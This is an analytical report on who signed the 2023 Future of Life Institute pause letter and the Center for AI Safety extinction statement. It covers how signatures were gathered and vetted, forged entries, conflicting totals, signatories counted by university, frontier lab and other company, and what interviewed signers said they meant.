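# Who signed the 2023 AI pause letter and extinction statement, and what their affiliations show about universities, companies and AI labs

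## What are the two statements, and how did names get onto them?

In the spring of 2023, two American nonprofits each published a warning about artificial intelligence and collected signatures for it. The Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a break of at least six months in training the largest AI systems (the pause letter). Two months later, the Center for AI Safety released a single sentence about the risk of human extinction from AI (the extinction statement). Professors, company executives and AI lab staff signed both, and people still cite the names as evidence of what academics, companies or AI labs believe. How well the names support such claims depends first on details such as exactly what the signatories agreed to and whether anyone checked that they had signed.

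### The two texts

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released its language model GPT-4 in mid-March 2023. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. Other AI research could continue. The pause was to be public and verifiable and include every key actor, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange one quickly. During the pause, labs and outside experts would write shared safety protocols for independent experts to audit. Developers and policymakers would also work on regulation, including new authorities for AI, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks for synthetic content, liability for harm, and public money for safety research.

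Rhetorical questions near the top of the letter raise four concerns: propaganda, the automation of jobs, nonhuman minds that might replace people, and the loss of control over civilisation. Someone who worried only about the first two could still find a reason to sign.

The letter does not define "more powerful". Margaret Mitchell, chief ethical scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, raised this in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. Staff at the Future of Life Institute gave a partial answer on 31 March in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). They said that the amount of computation in a training run is a good proxy for power, so a pause could apply above some threshold, and that the request concerned only the very few organisations able to train such models.

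According to the same FAQ, the institute's staff wrote the letter in consultation with AI experts, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and with the heads of several AI-focused NGOs. The institute's president, the physicist Max Tegmark, told Reuters that Elon Musk, the signatory who drew the most press, had no role in drafting the letter. But Musk's foundation is a major donor to the institute.

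The extinction statement came out on 30 May 2023 and is 22 words long. In the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, the signatories declare that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" ought to rank as a worldwide priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". That is all. There is nothing in it about how the risk would arise, how to reduce it or who should do the reducing, a gap noted at the time in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). The brevity was deliberate. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told the New York Times reporter Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, that he wanted to unite experts who disagreed about specific risks and remedies, and that a long menu of interventions "dilutes the message". (The Center was less restrained in its own headline, which placed the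 risk "on Scale with Nuclear War". The signatories had agreed only to "alongside".)

People who signed the pause letter endorsed, at least on its face, a specific policy with a deadline and a target. The extinction statement only ranks priorities, so its signatories could support almost any policy, including carrying on as before with more safety research. Some prominent people signed the statement but rejected the pause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed it after criticising the pause letter for its lack of "technical nuance about where we need the pause", according to Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023). Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had just left Google to speak freely about AI's dangers, also signed the statement in May. Fortune (2023) reported that he thought a pause made no sense because the research would then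 happen in China.

### Invitations and open forms

Both organisations first sought signatures from people they had chosen. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), an MIT course paper that was not peer reviewed, reports that the Future of Life Institute personally approached hundreds of leading researchers and industry figures and had their signatures weeks before the letter was published. This fits the institute's account that everyone outside the drafting group first learned of the letter when asked to sign it. The institute then let anyone sign by filling in a form on the web page.

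The Center for AI Safety sought signatures more narrowly. Its staff first showed the sentence to a few well-known experts, including Hinton. Roose reported that it then reached several of the major AI labs, where some employees signed. Hendrycks described the result as a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced such worries only in private. ABC's *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI* similarly reports that the Center released the text after convincing major industry players to go public. The web page also had a submission form, so some people presumably submitted their own names. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) states that the organisers verified signatories by email confirmation or personal contact.

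The Center then sorted the names under two labels, "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures". The labels seem to reflect whether the Center regarded someone as an AI researcher, so they are a poor guide to whether that person works at a university or a company. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, is listed as an AI Scientist, while Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, is listed as an Other Notable Figure. Martin Hellman and Joseph Sifakis are also listed as Other Notable Figures, though both are professors and winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize.

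Neither the institute's FAQ nor the Center's press release includes the number of people invited to sign or the number who declined. The Center noted that leaders from Meta had not signed, but not whether anyone had asked them. That day, a commenter beneath the Center's Effective Altruism Forum announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction Signed by AGI Labs, Top Academics*, asked whether the organisers had relied on personal networks that did not reach some firms, and whether company policy might have kept some employees from signing. Others noticed the absence of Musk, who had signed the pause letter, and guessed that the Center had left him out as too controversial. The Center did not reply in the thread on either point. People whose names are missing may therefore have refused to sign or never been invited.

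### Forged names on the pause letter

According to VICE's *The Open Letter to Stop 'Dangerous' AI Race Is a Huge Mess*, the institute published the letter on a Tuesday, which would be 28 March, six days after the date on the text. Before then, somebody had shared the embargoed page on social media, and strangers found the signature form, which added names to the public list without checking them first. Altman and Bill Gates both appeared near the top. The institute's vice-president, Anthony Aguirre, told Gorrell, in *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*, that both signatures were fake and that his colleagues had removed them and tightened the vetting. After the embargo lifted, Altman's name came back, so for a while the head of OpenAI appeared to be calling on his own company to stop work. The rapper Ja Rule's name was also added.

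One or more pranksters also added Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist. LeCun denied on Twitter that he had signed, and ITPro's *Tech pioneers call for six-month pause of "out-of-control" AI development* mentions several other people who said that someone had added them without their consent. In *FLI open letter*, a discussion thread on the forum LessWrong, one reader pointed out that the entry for Xi misspelled "People's Republic". Another, who had helped run an earlier petition, said that its organisers had read every name before posting it, which caused a delay of an hour or two. The institute was instead posting names first and deleting the fakes as staff noticed them.

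The institute soon stopped displaying new signatures, though it kept collecting them. It posted a notice that vetting had to catch up and that it had directly verified the names near the top. By 31 March, its staff had written in the FAQ that people had "maliciously" added names before the launch and that the process was now better.

The Future of Life Institute today describes two levels of checks. Every published name has passed an email check, filters for spam and duplicates, and a review by a member of the vetting team. A smaller group is marked "verified", which means that the institute has been in direct contact with the person or can link to a public declaration by them.

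The fake signatures discovered in the first days used the names of famous people, whose followers notice such things. A fake signature in an assistant professor's name would have gone unnoticed, so the earliest copies of the list are a poor basis for counting, at least below the first few hundred names, which came largely from personal invitations. One copy of the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, from the days when the displayed list was not being updated, includes Craig Peters of Getty Images twice and at least one "Professor" with no university. The later checks should have caught the duplicate, but they were meant to confirm that a real person signed, and the institute mentions no check on whether signatories hold the jobs they entered.

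### Why the totals disagree

Published figures for how many people signed the pause letter range from about a thousand to over fifty thousand, mostly because some count all the signatures submitted and others only those the institute had checked. The clearest source is The Brussels Times' *More than 12,000 signatories call for slowing down the development of AI*, an undated article that seems to come from the first weeks. According to the article, the letter had about 50,000 signatures, of which the institute had so far authenticated about a quarter. The low figure is from launch, when Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, counted the names then on display.

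| Date | Figure | What it seems to count | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 March 2023 | over 1,100 | names on display | Kahn |
| launch week | more than 30,000 | submissions | VICE |
| 31 March 2023 | more than 1,800 | names on display | Reuters |
| undated, probably spring 2023 | over 12,000 | authenticated signatures | The Brussels Times |
| within two months of the letter | over 50,000 | submissions | Struckman and Kupiec |
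| 3 August 2026 | 31,810 | published signatures, after checks | Future of Life Institute |

Two of these rows give similar figures but probably count different things. The "more than 30,000" in VICE's article, if it dates from launch week, must be a count of raw submissions, since the institute had authenticated far fewer even some time later. The 31,810 on the institute's page is the number left after vetting, and it is the best single figure for the size of the list. A total of 35,000 also circulates, but it matches neither the published count nor the submitted one.

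If the totals of 50,000 submissions and 31,810 published names are both right, at least 18,000 submissions never reached the published list. The totals don't show how many of those were forgeries and how many came from real people who ignored a confirmation email.

The same distinction probably explains why the institute's FAQ claims over 1,800 chief executives and over 1,500 professors, some 3,300 people in all, on a date when Reuters reported little more than 1,800 signatures for the whole letter. Only the institute could see the names it was holding back. The figures may also be later than the date at the top of the FAQ, which the institute calls a live document. Either way, they rely on job titles that the signatories typed in themselves, during a week when the vetting was behind.

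The extinction statement has a simpler history. Roose reported more than 350 signatories at its launch on 30 May, which is consistent with the looser figure of "over 300". The Center for AI Safety says it had confirmed them all, so there is no separate, unverified total to reconcile. The list includes physicists, philosophers and the musician Grimes, so Roose's description of the signatories as executives, researchers and engineers "working in A.I." doesn't fit everyone on it. The list also kept changing, so any count of it needs a date. In the copy of the *Statement on AI Risk* (2023) that the Wayback Machine, a web archive, saved on 31 May, neither Bill Gates nor the US congressman Ted Lieu is among the first eight names. In a later copy both are, and this time Gates's signature appears to be genuine.

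### Four terms for reading the lists

An *affiliation* is the employer or post listed beside a signatory's name, usually in the signatory's own words. The extinction statement lists Victoria Krakovna only as "Research Scientist, Google DeepMind", while the pause letter also lists her as a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, the organisation that ran the letter.

A *sector* is a type of employer: a university or public research institute, a frontier lab (a company that trains the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind), another company, or a nonprofit. Krakovna's post at DeepMind puts her in the frontier-lab sector. Some signatories fit more than one sector. Roger Grosse signed the extinction statement as a computer science professor at "University of Toronto and Anthropic", so anyone counting signatories by sector must either choose one for him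 or count him in both.

A group's *signing rate* is the number of its members who signed divided by the number who could have. If all 2,000 employees of a lab could sign and 40 did, its signing rate is 2%. The number who could have signed is fairly clear for the pause letter, because the form was open to anyone. It is less clear for the extinction statement, because the Center decided who counted as a scientist or a notable figure.

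The *agreement rate* is the share of the group that agrees with the text, whether or not they sign it. If a secret poll of all 2,000 employees of that lab found that 600 agreed with the statement, the agreement rate would be 30%, fifteen times the signing rate. The published lists give only the 40 names, so the number of employees and the number who agree have to come from other sources.

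## Who signed, by university, company and lab?

People at universities are the largest group both on the extinction statement and at the top of the pause letter's list of signatories. The two lists differ most in how many people from AI labs they include. By 31 May 2023, a day after its release, 58 people from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had signed the extinction statement, including all three chief executives. The first 1,341 entries on the pause letter include three people from DeepMind and nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic.

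These are hand counts, so the larger totals below may be off by a few names. The counts also depend on how one classifies people who have two jobs or have just left one.

### Coding rules

- A person's employer is the one printed beside their name on the list, even if they had just left another.
- Public research institutes, such as the Chinese Academy of Sciences, count as universities. So does Mila, the AI institute in Montreal that works closely with the city's universities.
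- Students and emeritus professors count under their university. Retired employees count under their company if they still give its name, but people who call themselves "former" or "ex-" staff do not.
- Anyone with posts at both a university and a company counts under the company. A separate row gives the number of such people.
- For other combinations, such as a university and a nonprofit, the first employer printed is the one that counts.
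- Google DeepMind is separate from the rest of Google. Subsidiaries with their own names, such as Microsoft's GitHub, count as other companies.
- A seat on a company's board does not count as a job there.

Inflection AI and Stability AI count as other companies here, though one could call them frontier labs because both trained their own large models in 2023. This choice affects only two names on the May list, chief executives Mustafa Suleyman of Inflection and Emad Mostaque of Stability.

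### The extinction statement

The Wayback Machine's copy of the Center for AI Safety's page from 31 May 2023 shows the list of signatories a day after the statement was released. The fullest list on the center's own site dates from October 2024 and has nearly twice as many names.

| Printed affiliation | 31 May 2023 | October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| University or public research institute only | about 255 | about 390 |
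| Google DeepMind | 33 | 64 |
| Rest of Google | 5 | 22 |
| OpenAI | 15 | 29 |
| Anthropic | 10 | 15 |
| Microsoft | 2 | 6 |
| Meta | 0 | 2 |
| Amazon | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone else | about 55 | about 160 |
| **All names** | **376** | **about 690** |
| Company staff above who also have a university post | 4 | 5 |

About 68% of the signatories on the earlier list gave only a university or public institute as their affiliation, and 17% worked for Google, OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft. By October 2024 the academic share had fallen to about 56%, although the number of academics had grown by more than a hundred. The four companies' share had risen slightly, to 20%.

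The "everyone else" group grew faster than either the academics or the staff of the four companies as a whole. In May 2023 it included just under 30 people at nonprofits and about 16 at other companies. The rest were politicians, officials, writers and one musician. The group roughly tripled over the next 17 months. The newcomers included a former prime minister of Nepal, an Apollo 9 astronaut, several journalists and many executives of firms that have little to do with training AI models. Even so, the Center labeled a little under half of all signatories as AI scientists on both dates.

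Academic signatures are spread across many universities. On the list of 31 May, the universities of Toronto and Oxford have 11 names each, Stanford has 10, and MIT and the University of California, Berkeley have 7 each. (These figures include second posts, so the economist Eva Vivalt counts for both Toronto and Oxford.) DeepMind has three times as many names as Toronto or Oxford, and OpenAI also has more than any university. The employers with the most signatures are labs, even though academics outnumber lab staff by about four to one.

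The lab signatories range from founders to ordinary staff. Six of Anthropic's ten signatories are its chief executive, its president and four people listed as co-founders. At OpenAI, Altman signed along with the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the chief technology officer, Mira Murati. Seven of OpenAI's fifteen signatories have the title "Member of Technical Staff", which the company gives to researchers and engineers at many levels. Most of DeepMind's 33 are research scientists.

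Job titles only partly show whether most of these people worked on AI risk. Nine of the 58 lab signatories have a title that mentions alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), responsibility, governance or policy. The true number working on such questions is higher, because a title like "Research Scientist" doesn't specify a person's subject. Krakovna, the Future of Life Institute co-founder, has that title at DeepMind. But some signatories clearly worked on making the models more capable. Nicholas Joseph, for example, led Anthropic's team for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model.

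#### The people labelled "AI Scientists"

The company share is larger if only the people the Center labeled "AI Scientists" are counted. Of the 376 people on the May list, 161 had this label. A hundred of them gave only a university or public institute as their affiliation, and 53 worked for Google, OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft, four of them jointly with a university. The other eight were at nonprofits and smaller companies. A third of the people with the label thus worked for one of the four companies, compared with 17% of all signatories. In October 2024, about 310 people had the label, of whom about 160 had only academic affiliations and 114 (37%) worked for the four companies.

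The label is fairly rough, however. Tegmark, who gave his title as "Professor" at an MIT centre for AI and physics, is listed as an AI Scientist, and so is the Cornell mathematician Lionel Levine. Dave Livingston is listed as an Other Notable Figure, although his emeritus title includes "AI". The October 2024 list has a director of marketing science at Meta as an AI Scientist and the head of AI research at Google Cloud as an Other Notable Figure. Such mistakes go in both directions and probably change the totals by a few per cent.

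#### Academics outside AI

About 155 of the roughly 255 academics on the May list are labelled "Other Notable Figures", so the Center did not count around 60% of the academic signatories as AI researchers. The proportion was nearly the same in October 2024. A few of the 155 are computer scientists, such as Nelma Moreira of the University of Porto, so the share working outside computing is a little lower.

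Philosophers and physicists are especially common. Twenty of the 155 have a printed title in philosophy and 17 in physics or astronomy. The group also includes lawyers, economists, psychologists, a historian and a professor of art.

This weakens the list as evidence for some claims more than others. A physicist has no special knowledge of whether language models could become uncontrollable, so "250 academics warn of AI extinction" is much weaker evidence than it sounds. But the statement compares AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and a few of the non-AI signatories know about those. Stephen Luby is a professor of infectious diseases at Stanford, and Carl Robichaud funded work on nuclear weapons at Longview Philanthropy. They can judge one side of the comparison well but would have to rely on others for the AI side.

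#### Meta and Amazon

Nobody on the list of 31 May gives Meta, Amazon, Apple, Nvidia or IBM as an employer. Journalists paid less attention to the other companies' absence than to Meta's. The AI news site The Decoder noticed Meta's absence at launch and pointed out that Meta's LeCun had not signed, although Hinton and Bengio, who shared a Turing Award with him, had.

The list initially had no one from Meta either, but by October 2024 it included Felix Juefei Xu, a research scientist at Meta AI, and Angie French, the marketing science director. Still, no leader of Meta's AI research had signed. IBM and xAI, Musk's AI lab, each had two signatories by then. The Chinese companies ByteDance and SenseTime each had one researcher on the list, and Amazon still had no signatories.

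### The pause letter

Counting the pause letter's signatories is harder, because there are many more names and much poorer information about them. Career Settler's blog post *List of Signatories in the Letter* (2023) reproduces the list from the launch period, probably from between 29 and 31 March, judging by the number of names. It shows which names the institute displayed most prominently when journalists were writing about the letter.

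The first 1,341 entries in this copy are about 4% of the 31,810 signatures that the Future of Life Institute now reports. The copy is on a blog, but the top of it seems accurate, since its descriptions of Russell, Harari, Musk and other prominent signatories match those in a launch press release on the site of the Australian news agency AAP (2023).

The order of the names matters a good deal, as a count of the first two hundred entries shows.

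| Printed affiliation | Entries 1–100 | Entries 101–200 |
|---|---|---|
| University or public research institute | about 55 | 90 |
| DeepMind | 3 | 0 |
| Meta | 1 | 0 |
| Other companies | about 20 | 7 |
| Nonprofits | about 14 | 3 |
| Other or unclear | about 6 | 0 |
| **People** | **99** | **100** |

(The first column adds up to 99 because Craig Peters of Getty Images appears twice.)

Just over half of the first hundred signatories listed on the pause letter were academics, and most of the rest were company founders and nonprofit directors. In the next hundred, nine out of ten were academics. The institute evidently listed its best-known signatories first, followed by a long run of professors. Any statement about "the signatories" therefore needs to specify how much of the list it covers.

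Further down the list, the professors are followed by researchers and software engineers, and then by the general public. About 70 of the hundred entries starting at number 1,001 name no employer. Many give only a name, and others add only an occupation or a phrase such as "concerned citizen", so these people can't sensibly be divided between sectors. The institute reported more than 1,500 professors in its FAQ, although more may have signed since. That would be about 5% of the 31,810 published names, compared with roughly 70% of the first two hundred.

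The academics who signed the pause letter are spread even more thinly across universities than those who signed the extinction statement. The University of Michigan has five of the first two hundred names, and no university has more. As with the extinction statement, many of the professors work outside AI. At least a dozen are physicists or astronomers, and others include a chemist, a materials scientist and a professor of molecular evolution. The exact share can't be calculated because so many entries list only "Professor" and a university.

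#### Lab and technology company staff

For individual employers one can search the whole copy. The table puts the results next to the figures for the extinction statement.

| Printed employer | Pause letter, late March 2023 (first 1,341 entries) | Extinction statement, 31 May 2023 (376 names) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 3 | 33 |
| Rest of Google | 4 | 5 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 15 |
| Anthropic | 0 | 10 |
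| Microsoft | 8 | 2 |
| Meta | 3 | 0 |
| Amazon | 2 | 0 |
| Of these, jointly with a university | 1 | 4 |

The three DeepMind signatories are the research scientists Krakovna, Zachary Kenton and Ramana Kumar. They appear at numbers 18, 24 and 25, high enough that the institute had probably dealt with them directly. The four from the rest of Google are Nancy Chang, a research scientist, and the software engineers Nick Brown, Robert O'Callahan and Santiago Gutierrez Alzate. Meta's three are two engineers, Maxim Khesin and Gabriel Barbosa Nunes, and Christopher Reardon, who was head of design for the company's responsible AI work. Most of Microsoft's eight are software engineers. The others include a data scientist, Jennifer Waldern, and a student researcher who also names an Indian university.

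No one in this group ran a lab or a large AI research division, and their signatures did not commit their employers to anything. Fortune reported on 29 March that Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had not yet commented on the letter.

Judging by the launch list, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic avoided the pause letter. Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, however, all have more names on it than on the May version of the extinction statement. This is probably because of how the organisers collected signatures. Any engineer at Microsoft could fill in the institute's form, whereas the Center concentrated on senior people and AI researchers. The copy of the pause letter's signatory list is also more than three times as long as the statement's. The figures for Microsoft, Meta and Amazon are therefore weak evidence of which text their staff preferred.

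The DeepMind comparison also needs correcting, because Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, in April 2023, between the two statements. Some of the 33 people listed at Google DeepMind in May had probably worked under the Google name in March. A safer comparison is for Google as a whole, including DeepMind, where the count still rose from 7 names to 38. The change from none to 25 at OpenAI and Anthropic doesn't depend on any reorganisation.

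ServiceNow and Mila each had more signatories in the same copy of the launch list than DeepMind or any other frontier lab. Six worked at ServiceNow, a business software company with its own AI research group. At least 13 listed Mila, where Bengio was scientific director, as their affiliation, and most of them were students.

#### How far to trust these figures

*Musk, Wozniak, Bengio*, an article The Decoder published at the launch, found three DeepMind researchers, one Google developer and nobody from OpenAI among 1,125 signatories. The count above matches for DeepMind and OpenAI but has four people from Google. The list counted here has about 200 more names, but they don't obviously explain the difference, because all four Google employees come before number 850. The institute may have added some of the extra names to the middle of the list after the article appeared, since it seems to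 have grouped people by occupation. The Decoder may also have missed a few.

The lower entries are less reliable than the top ones because the institute's vetting was behind that week. Two have some independent support, since Chang also signed the extinction statement, whose signatories the Center for AI Safety verified, and Waldern had signed it by October 2024. The only evidence for the remaining Google and Microsoft names is what someone entered in a form.

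The list also shows signs of careless editing. Entry 330 is the former US senator Timothy Wirth, whose description mentions his Senate career and a Stanford doctorate. Entry 652, Elias Sundqvist, has the same description word for word. A software or copying error must have caused this, and similar errors involving less conspicuous jobs would be very hard to find.

Missing employers are probably a bigger problem than false ones. Dozens of people entered only "Software Engineer", and a Google engineer who did so would not be counted under any company. The company figures for the pause letter are therefore closer to minimums, if the entries are genuine. This hardly affects the extinction statement, since almost all of its signatories are listed with an employer.

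### Who signed both?

About 99 of the 376 people who had signed the extinction statement by 31 May, or roughly one in four, also appear in the launch copy of the pause letter. The real overlap must be at least a little larger, because the copy leaves out people who signed the letter after the first few days.

Few lab staff signed both. Of the 65 extinction signatories at Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, only four (6%) had signed the pause letter by then: Krakovna, Kenton, Kumar and Chang. Among the other 311 signatories, about 95 (31%) had signed it, about five times the rate at the four companies.

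This comparison is better evidence of a difference between sectors than the raw totals, which partly reflect whom each organisation approached. The Center made a point of approaching the labs. Everyone in the comparison had signed a public warning about extinction, but the lab employees were still much less likely to be on record asking for a pause. Some of the gap could come from invitations, since the Future of Life Institute may have invited more of the academics than of the lab staff before the launch, but the form was open to all of them.

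The best-known people who signed both the letter and the statement are mostly academics and heads of nonprofits, including Bengio, Russell, Tegmark, Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology, and Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward). Company heads who signed both include Mostaque of Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, and Connor Leahy of Conjecture, a small company that works on alignment. Mostaque was the only person on both lists who ran a company known for large generative models.

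Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the heads of the three frontier labs, signed only the extinction statement. None of them is in the launch copy of the pause letter, which must date from after the institute removed Altman's forged signature. Many of the people directly below them also signed only the extinction statement, including Sutskever and Murati at OpenAI, Shane Legg at DeepMind and Daniela Amodei at Anthropic. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, its chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, and Suleyman of Inflection AI did the same.

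Some people who signed only one of the two lists did not work for a lab. Hinton signed only the extinction statement. Musk, Steve Wozniak, Yuval Noah Harari and the physicist John Hopfield, who invented an early kind of neural network, signed only the pause letter. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University who often criticises the AI industry, also signed only the letter. The Decoder described him as "currently missing" from the extinction statement at launch, and his name was still absent in October 2024.

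### Where the coding rules change the result

Hinton is the first name on the extinction statement, which lists him as an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto. He had left Google only weeks earlier. Coding him by his most recent full employer would raise the "rest of Google" figure from five to six, which hardly affects the totals. His classification matters more when people cite him by name, which they do far more often than they cite the totals. He is a reasonable example both of academic opinion and of what someone concluded after years inside a technology company.

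How people with joint posts are counted matters more for the smaller labs. Roger Grosse and Samuel Bowman are professors who also work at Anthropic, and counting them under their universities would cut Anthropic's total on 31 May from ten to eight. David Silver of University College London and Elad Hazan of Princeton also work at DeepMind, where the same change would cut the total from 33 to 31. If all four count as academics, the listed AI scientists go from 100 academics and 53 company staff to 104 and 49. Either way, academics outnumber company researchers by about two to one.

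Adam D'Angelo signed the extinction statement as chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora and a board member of OpenAI. Counting board members would give OpenAI 16 names. This could be justified because a director has more power over a lab than most of its researchers, but D'Angelo's main job was at Quora.

Microsoft's total is the least certain on the pause letter. A test engineer named Michal Cerbak appears twice, once as a Microsoft employee and once as formerly of Microsoft, Skype and Sun Microsystems. Leaving him out reduces the total to seven. Another signatory worked on GitHub Copilot, an AI coding tool, and another at LinkedIn. Counting these two, because Microsoft owns both companies, would raise the total to ten.

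The current version of the extinction statement lists some signatories under the jobs they held when they signed. In January 2026 the Center for AI Safety still listed Sutskever as OpenAI's chief scientist and Murati as its chief technology officer. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and now runs Safe Superintelligence, according to the technology site Notebookcheck. The older affiliations suit a study of 2023, but the 29 people listed under OpenAI in October 2024 did not all work there at that date.

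## What did signers mean by signing?

The lists show who signed but not what they believed, and many signatories later gave reasons that nobody could have guessed from the texts. Some signed the pause letter without wanting a pause, and at least one person signed the extinction statement without believing that AI could cause extinction.

### Interviews with early signatories of the pause letter

Struckman and Kupiec, the two students who wrote the MIT course paper, asked early signatories why they had signed. They emailed the first hundred whose addresses they could find online, as well as nearly every early signatory from MIT, since an email from a fellow MIT address was sure to arrive. They sent 143 emails and received 37 contributions, a response rate of about 26%. They spoke with 21 of the contributors, and the other 16 seem to have filled in one of two online questionnaires. Nearly all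 of this took place between 20 April and 8 May 2023, about a month after the letter was published.

Almost none of the contributors had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and more than a few thought a pause was unrealistic or even the wrong step. A large majority did not foresee the apocalyptic scenario described in parts of the letter. Only "a few" shared the letter's focus on existential risk (a threat to humanity's survival).

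Some people signed the letter despite disagreeing with much of it. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". He signed because he saw the letter as the first public statement by many technology leaders that AI is too important to leave to the free market. His own worries were about political and economic polarisation, phishing emails and the loss of white-collar jobs. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a research director at Northeastern University, thought the letter made the wrong request for the wrong reasons, but expected its famous signatories to give it some public impact. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter.

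Alessandro Perilli, who runs a British research firm, signed a letter asking OpenAI to stop training its most powerful models, but he told the students that he did not want OpenAI or any other company to stop what it was doing. He said he wanted regulation that would let outsiders examine the training data and methods behind new systems.

Other contributors sincerely supported a pause. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience at the University of British Columbia, thought it would be "a particularly wise decision" to step back and let everyone breathe. Simon Mendelsohn, a software developer, wanted humanity to have more time to prepare. James Koppel, who trains software engineers and worries most about extinction, went further than the letter. He thought nobody could safely build anything more powerful than GPT-4, and even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity was reason enough not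 to try.

People who disliked the letter did not always have milder views than its supporters. Vardi, Phillip Isola of MIT and an anonymous contributor raised the idea of controlling advanced AI as tightly as nuclear and biological weapons, though they were not all equally sure about it. Such controls would restrict developers far more than a six-month pause.

#### Whom they wanted to reach

Struckman and Kupiec found that the contributors mainly wanted attention, from three groups of people: the developers of large models, regulators and the public.

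Many contributors sympathised with the developers and blamed competition, because a company that slowed down alone would fall behind rivals it had no reason to trust. Reiner believed the letter gave cautious companies some cover. Perilli doubted it would work, because he thought people with a once-in-a-lifetime chance to build AI as capable as a human would not let a group of researchers stop them.

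Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol, signed with regulators in mind, saying that a thousand signatures would not make a difference but regulators would. Alessandro Saffiotti, a computer scientist at Örebro University in Sweden, wanted to alert politicians and the public to uncontrolled AI development. John Edwards, an emeritus professor at Aston Business School, had little faith in governments, which he thought understood technology mostly as a source of tax revenue.

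For others, public attention was enough. Joe Kwon, who works on making models behave as expected in unfamiliar situations, would have been happy with more public discussion of the risks even if the moratorium failed. Koppel said he would do a lot to convince one more person to take the risks seriously.

The contributors agreed on less than the letter covered. They all thought that companies were developing AI too fast, and none of them wanted to leave AI entirely to the free market. Their fears ranged from scammers who clone a relative's voice to the use of AI in war, and most mentioned job losses.

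### How much the interviews show

The interviews give much stronger evidence that signers of the pause letter thought AI development was too fast than that they thought a six-month pause was the right response or that humanity might lose control of its future. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist at the University of the Witwatersrand in South Africa, said that nobody agrees with everything in such a document. He had weighed it up and found that "on average the sentiment is aligned with what I believe".

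So not all of the ninety academics among entries 101 to 200 on the launch list favoured a pause, though some surely did. A signature alone does not distinguish someone like Koppel from someone like Perilli.

Outside the study, Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas who was spending the year at OpenAI, tells a similar story in *If AI scaling is to be shut down, let it be for a coherent reason*. A friend of his in academic AI had long doubted predictions of doom but signed the pause letter. By Aaronson's account, the friend and his colleagues had written papers on ChatGPT's safety problems. The papers became obsolete within months, when OpenAI released GPT-4, and the friend did not want to have to throw his work away again. Aaronson joked that six months might not save civilisation but was just enough time to get papers into AI conferences.

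The study is too small and too selective to show how common each view was. Three-quarters of the emails led to no contribution, and the people who replied may have been those with the most complicated feelings about having signed. The method probably favoured academics, because professors are more likely than chief executives to publish their email addresses. None of the signatories whose jobs the paper gives worked at a frontier lab. The paper describes its findings mostly in words like "few" and "many". The contributors spoke after weeks of public criticism of the letter, and some may have remembered their hopes as lower than they had been. They all approved how the paper represented them, which makes the quotations more reliable but may have let people soften what they had said.

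The main limitation of Struckman and Kupiec's study, which they acknowledge in a footnote, is that it included only people who had signed. Suppose that nine in ten signatories think AI development is too fast. The two groups differ greatly on that question if only one in ten of their colleagues who did not sign agree, but not at all if nine in ten do. To tell these cases apart, one would have to ask people who did not sign.

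### Is the extinction statement easier to interpret?

In one respect it is. Since it proposes no policy, nobody could sign it while rejecting the remedy, as Baeza-Yates did with the pause letter. But it gives no probability for the "risk" and no cost for making it a "priority". People could sign it in good faith for at least three different reasons:

- They think that AI will probably cause human extinction unless people do something drastic.
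- They think that extinction is unlikely, or that nobody knows how likely it is, but that even a small chance deserves attention.
- They want more research on making AI safe and have no firm view about the odds.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that advanced AI would kill everyone, belongs in the first group. In Fast Company's *What is the real point of all these letters warning about AI*, he called the sentence "a tent large enough to include me". He said it sounds true both to people who share his view and to people who think the problem is more or less under control, though not for certain.

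Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, is in the second group. He later told an interviewer that nobody knows the probability or timescale of a catastrophe but that the chance is not zero. He had thought hard about signing and would have liked an extra sentence about AI's benefits. He signed because he wanted credible people to oppose the idea that there was no risk, which he associated with Yann LeCun at Meta. Hassabis calls himself a cautious optimist, yet he signed the same statement as Yudkowsky, who expects disaster by default.

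The third reason is harder to find on its own, because people who want more safety work usually also mention the danger. Bruce Schneier, a security expert at the Harvard Kennedy School, comes close. He thought society could surely spend as much effort on AI risk as on future pandemics, which he considered "a really low bar". But two days after the statement's release, he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, "I actually don't think that AI poses a risk to human extinction." He had read the statement as putting AI in the same category as pandemics and nuclear weapons. The headlines about extinction surprised him, and he admitted that he should have paid more attention to that word.

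A security expert misread this short sentence, so other signatories may have too, but one case doesn't show how many did.

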